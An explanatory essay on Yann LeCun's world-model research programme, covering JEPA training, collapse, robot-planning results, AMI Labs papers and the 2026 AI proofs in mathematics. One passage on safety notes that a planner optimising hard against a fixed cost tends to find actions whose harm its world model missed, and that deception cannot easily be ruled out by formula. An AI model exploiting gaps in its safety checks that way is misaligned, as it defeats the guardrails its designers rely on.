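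Learning the rule can require a surprisingly definite amount of training. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), machines with a spatial memory learned modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock) from short inputs and were then tested on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols. All the runs trained on lengths up to 10 failed, while all those trained on lengths up to 20 succeeded. On binary addition, machines trained up to length 10 gave correct sums within that range but scored only 72% to 83% on the long inputs. Training up to length 20 removed nearly all the errors on hundred-bit numbers. A machine can therefore give correct answers throughout its training range and still have learned the wrong rule, and a modest amount of further data of the same kind can fix this.

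This counts against the stronger versions of Marcus's argument. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) holds that a trained network stores "a record of outcomes" while algebra stores an operation, and that more data only lengthens the record. But the parity networks learned an operation from examples. Marcus can partly answer that the design again supplies part of the rule, because a recurrent network reuses one step at every position in time, much as a convolutional network reuses one filter at every position in space.

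The evidence on LLMs is harder to interpret. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) collected corrections to a model's mistakes on 10 by 10 mazes and put them into its prompt. These corrections also helped substantially on 15 by 15 mazes, which contain positions that the smaller ones lack. But *Can Large Language Models be a Cardinality Estimator?* (2026), which is about predicting how many rows a database query will return, states that LLMs handle unseen tasks largely by interpolation and that generalising to wholly new query types without examples is impossible. It takes this from earlier studies as a reason for adding the new types to the training data, and that support is far too weak for the word "impossible".

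*Elicitation Matters* (2026) includes a test much like the squaring example. An LLM was given a few points from a bell curve and had to predict the curve's value at inputs far beyond them. In all three cases reported, it correctly predicted values close to zero, whereas a ReLU network fitted to such points could easily continue in a sloping straight line. The LLM may have recognised the shape, because bell curves are common in the text that LLMs train on.

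## What path to human-level AI did LeCun propose, and how has it fared?

LeCun proposed that a machine should learn how the world works mainly by watching it, and then choose actions by predicting their results. He set out the plan in June 2022, about six months before MLST released episode 86. Since then, models of this kind have controlled robot arms and solved simulated tasks, but none is close to human-level AI. LLMs, which LeCun considers a dead end, have meanwhile advanced much further than his arguments implied they would, especially in mathematics.

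### Why LeCun thinks reward isn't enough

In *Reward is Enough*, Silver and his co-authors give the example of a squirrel that maximises the food it eats. To do this, it has to see, remember where it buried its nuts and cope with other squirrels, so one simple reward could produce all these abilities. The paper gives no guarantee about how much experience this would take.

LeCun's main objection to reinforcement learning is its inefficiency. A reward is a single number, and it often arrives long after the actions that earned it. In chess, as LeCun and Manyika discuss, the system gets no feedback on its moves until the game ends, and must then work out how much each move contributed to the result. By contrast, a video provides millions of pixel values to predict every second, and nobody has to score them. LeCun has long compared learning to a cake, in which self-supervised learning is the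 cake, learning from human labels is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry.

His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, adds a more technical reason. In most reinforcement learning, the environment provides the reward according to a formula the system doesn't know, so the system can only find out what works by trying it. LeCun proposes building the formula into the system, so that it can calculate which change to its planned actions would improve the result without first trying harmful ones, such as driving off a cliff.

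The two sides are closer than the titles suggest, because LeCun's proposed machine also optimises a number. They disagree about where most of a machine's knowledge should come from. The way AI companies now train LLMs partly supports both sides. The models first learn to predict text, which is self-supervised learning, and then improve through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The second stage has mattered more than LeCun implied when he compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake, but it starts from a model that has already learned a great deal by prediction.

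### What augmentation teaches a network to ignore

If one copy of a dog photograph is cropped and another is tinted blue, a network can give both the same embedding only by discarding the framing and the tint, which leaves what the copies share, such as the dog's shape. Nobody has labelled the dog, but whoever chose the alterations has supplied the knowledge that colour doesn't matter, which is a bad assumption if the task is to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

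In the spectral paper, which takes up most of Balestriero's half of the episode, he and LeCun proved that the non-contrastive method VICReg corresponds to an older technique that keeps neighbours close together, while the contrastive method SimCLR corresponds to one meant to preserve distances across the whole dataset. In both cases, the augmentations determine which items count as similar, so the result is useful only if that similarity suits the final task.

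Augmentation also can't teach a network to ignore anything the augmentation leaves unchanged. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) point out in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that two crops of one photograph have the same lighting and viewpoint. They call such pairs "bad views" and prefer "good views", which are two separate observations of one scene.

### The 2022 design

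LeCun's position paper divides the machine into six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
- The world model predicts how that state will change, including as a result of the machine's own actions.
- The cost module produces a number that is high when things are bad. One part of it is fixed by the designer, and the other, the critic, learns to predict future costs.
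- The actor proposes actions.
- Short-term memory stores past, current and predicted states.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the state after the first action, uses that to predict the state after the second, and so on. The cost module scores the predicted states, and the actor changes the sequence to lower the total score. The machine then carries out the first action or two, observes the result and plans again. Because this is slow, LeCun adds a second mode in which a network learns to imitate the planner's choices and act without planning, much as driving becomes a habit.

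LeCun relies on the fixed part of the cost to keep the system safe. A designer could assign a very high cost to a robot arm moving fast near a person, and the planner would reject any sequence of actions that it predicts would lead to this. AMI Labs similarly describes planning "subject to safety guardrails" on its website.

This has a real advantage over only training a model to behave well, because the machine checks every plan against the cost before acting. But the check depends on accurate predictions, and a planner that searches hard for low-cost actions will tend to find ones whose harm the world model failed to predict. Nobody knows how to write a limit on deception as a formula, either, though it is easy to write one for speed.

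### How a JEPA learns

LeCun wants the world model to be a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts embeddings instead of pixels. He prefers embeddings because most details of a video are unpredictable. An LLM can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible video frame. LeCun compares his solution to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas while ignoring where its individual molecules are.

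Training a JEPA for planning works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the current frame, x, into an embedding, f(x).
2. The same encoder, or a close copy, turns a later frame, y, into f(y).
3. A predictor receives f(x) and the action taken, a, and outputs a guess, p(f(x), a).
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the squared distance between p(f(x), a) and f(y).

If leaves are fluttering in the background, the encoder can make the prediction easier by leaving their motion out of the embedding. But it can make the prediction easier still by giving every frame the same embedding. This failure, called collapse, can also happen in networks trained on altered copies of pictures.

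Researchers prevent collapse by adding a second term to what the training minimises. In VICReg, this term penalises embeddings that vary too little or whose coordinates duplicate one another. Other JEPAs have relied on tricks such as a slowly updated copy of the encoder. LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun published in November 2025, replaces these tricks with a term called SIGReg, which pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution. SIGReg projects a batch of embeddings onto many random lines and measures how far the distribution of points on each line is from a standard bell curve. A collapsed encoder receives a large penalty because all its points land in the same place.

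SIGReg has made JEPAs much simpler to train. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues) needed only two loss terms, while earlier work had used up to six. Its model, with about 15 million parameters, was trained on a single graphics processor in hours. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) later removed SIGReg from that model in *LeWAM*, and simple probes of its embeddings then recovered nothing.

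However, avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee that the embedding captures relevant information. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that JEPAs can favour irrelevant features that persist from frame to frame. Such features, like a fixed pattern on a wall, are easy to predict.

### Were the ideas new?

Gary Marcus thought LeCun's ideas were not new. In *How New are Yann LeCun's “New” Ideas?*, Marcus (2022) compared LeCun's recent remarks with earlier ones by Marcus, and some were strikingly similar. LeCun had said that the field had built a ladder but wanted to go to the moon, and Marcus had used nearly the same image about deep learning in 2012. Marcus also pointed out that Jürgen Schmidhuber, another deep learning pioneer, had tried to build predictive world models in the 1990s. Schmidhuber complained that LeCun rehashed old work without citing it.

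Marcus has a good case about the diagnosis and about credit. But LeCun acknowledges in his position paper that other people had already formulated almost all of its ideas, and he claims only to combine them. Their remedies also differ, since Marcus wanted to combine deep learning with symbol manipulation, whereas LeCun wants systems to reason through optimisation in a space of learned embeddings. Whether the combined system works seems to matter more than who thought of its parts.

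### The case against LLMs

In the conversation with Manyika, published in early 2026, LeCun gives three limitations of LLMs. They are trained to predict every detail of their input, which works for text but not for video. They lack a world model to plan with. They also need training for every situation they may encounter, so an unusual version of a question can make a system that seemed brilliant look "totally stupid".

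The last point sounds like Marcus's old complaint about neural networks. It is in slight tension with LeCun's 2021 argument that working outside the training data is normal, but the two are compatible, since being outside the convex hull of the data is different from meeting a kind of question that the data don't cover. Still, LeCun now worries about much the same failures as the people he was arguing with.

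In an April lecture, LeCun called the industry's expectation that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He added that systems that act without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous.

LeCun also compares the amount of data that LLMs and children take in, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported on 30 November in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (pieces of text) of about three bytes each, which he rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, or 115 terabytes over that time. So a small child has seen as much data as the largest LLMs have read, and LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce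 human-level AI.

The arithmetic is fine, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a byte of video is less informative than a byte of text. Consecutive moments of vision are nearly identical, while text is already a condensed record of what people have found worth writing down. People blind from birth receive almost none of those 115 terabytes and are as intelligent as anyone else, though they do have touch, hearing and a body to act with, which LeCun could say is what matters. The comparison is better evidence of a huge supply of untapped training data than of text being insufficient.

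It also doesn't apply directly to models that train on images and video as well as text. LeCun's separate objection to those is that cutting video into small squares and treating them like words, as many researchers have tried, "doesn't work that well" because the model still has to predict unpredictable details.

### Results with world models

The best-known demonstration is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, while LeCun was still there. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the model has 1.2 billion parameters and learned from over a million hours of internet video. After training on just 62 hours of unlabelled robot data, it could control a robot arm it had no data from, without rewards or task-specific training. This roughly matches LeCun's prediction that a system can get most of its knowledge from watching and needs only a little experience of acting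 to use it.

Planning by predicting embeddings took about 16 seconds per action, while a comparable system that generated pixels took about four minutes. Even 16 seconds is still very slow for a robot.

Harder tasks revealed a weakness in LeWorldModel's planning, which tries random action sequences, keeps the best ones and samples new sequences around them. Fu and colleagues tested it on ten simulated tasks in which it had to reach a state shown in a goal image. It succeeded 51% of the time on average, but only 3% of the time on a task called Transport. Balestriero is an author of both papers, so there is little reason to suspect the comparison is unfair to the older model.

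Fu and colleagues' own model, LeWAM, learns from recordings which actions are likely and uses its world model to refine them. The table shows the average success rates.

| Test | LeWorldModel | LeWAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten tasks | 50.9% | 93.5% |
| Tasks with a lot of physical contact | 28.6% | 89.7% |
| Four tasks with the goal 100 steps away | 10.9% | 46.2% |

LeWAM also planned 32 times faster. This is encouraging for LeCun's overall design, which always included an actor, but less so for the idea that a good world model makes planning easy, because much of the gain came from learning which actions to try. Even LeWAM failed more than half the time when the goal was 100 steps away, and human-level planning involves far longer sequences.

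### What AMI Labs has produced

Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that AMI Labs has $1.03 billion in funding. The company doesn't expect to sell a product for about five years, so for now research papers are the main way to judge it.

The most ambitious paper is Balestriero and LeCun's from October 2026, on which both list AMI Labs as an affiliation. It concerns the Platonic representation hypothesis, the conjecture that as models grow, those trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, come to represent the world in the same way. Researchers measure this by taking 1,024 images with matching texts, finding each item's ten nearest neighbours according to an image model and according to a text model, and counting how many neighbours the two lists share. By chance, the lists would share about 1% of their neighbours.

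Balestriero and LeCun trained a text JEPA on good views, meaning pairs of texts about the same image. With 109 million parameters, it reached 18.4% agreement with the image model DINOv2, while Qwen2.5-72B, an LLM about 660 times larger, reached 15.4%. On the same texts, the JEPA needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-word prediction to reach a given level of agreement. Balestriero and LeCun explain this by treating next-word prediction as a JEPA whose views are bad because the beginning of a document and its continuation share a writing style as well as a subject.

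The efficiency is impressive, but the JEPA, unlike the LLM, was given information about which texts described the same image. Agreement with an image model is also a narrow measure, and weak evidence about whether a system can reason. The paper's analysis doesn't cover JEPAs that predict the results of actions, the kind LeCun's plan depends on.

The paper also proves a theorem that, under certain assumptions, JEPAs trained separately on images and on text learn the same embedding, apart from a rotation. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, showed that these assumptions fail in the case that motivates the theorem, where both views show exactly the same state of the world.

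An example with three equally common scenes shows why. One encoder might give them the embeddings 1.22, −1.22 and 0, and another 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Both encoders satisfy the training constraints (a mean of zero and a variance of one) and give two views of the same scene identical embeddings, so both get a perfect score. Yet the two sets of embeddings are uncorrelated, and no rotation turns one into the other. The theorem isn't false, because it assumes this can't happen, but it doesn't explain the experiments. Li accepts that the experiments are still evidence that better views help, which is probably the more useful result.

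### The mathematical proofs of 2026

The strongest evidence against LeCun's view of LLMs comes from mathematics. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede report that AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, and that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about how fluids move, in September and hundreds more results in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library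 have "full confidence" in the proof.

De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs should give people understanding and that these don't. That is a reasonable standard for mathematics, but it doesn't support LeCun's claim, which was about what the machines can do.

A better defence is that these systems aren't LLMs in his sense. LeCun distinguishes a "pure LLM", which produces its answer one token at a time, from systems that generate many candidates and select the best. In the conversation with Manyika, he notes that a computer can check proofs and programs automatically, so a system can rate its own attempts. Lean is such a checker. The work on the Riemann hypothesis also involved a lot of human help. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge guided the models over months, and thinks that current AI could not have done it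 alone. This fits LeCun's prediction that scientists will work with AI for a long time as an adviser works with a PhD student.

But the defence makes his claim much weaker. The AI industry is betting on LLMs combined with tools, checkers and search, not on pure LLMs, and those combined systems produced the proofs. LeCun called this kind of search "very primitive" and said that search should take place in an abstract space of embeddings, not among tokens, but searching among tokens was evidently good enough for the Riemann hypothesis. These systems can also prove theorems that nobody had proved before, which makes it hard to maintain that they need training for every situation they may meet.

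LeCun had already conceded part of this. In Seoul on 12 October, as reported in IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that LLMs do very well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. As evidence, he said that no company has built a fully self-driving car, although a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours.

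The proofs don't affect this narrower claim, because a proof can be checked entirely on a computer. His argument about the four-year-old appeared in the news ten days after the Riemann announcement, but the news report doesn't say when the interview took place, so he may not have been responding to the announcement. LeCun doesn't expect his own approach to settle the matter soon either. At Brown, he said that within five years people might "at the very best" be convinced they are on a good path to human-level intelligence.
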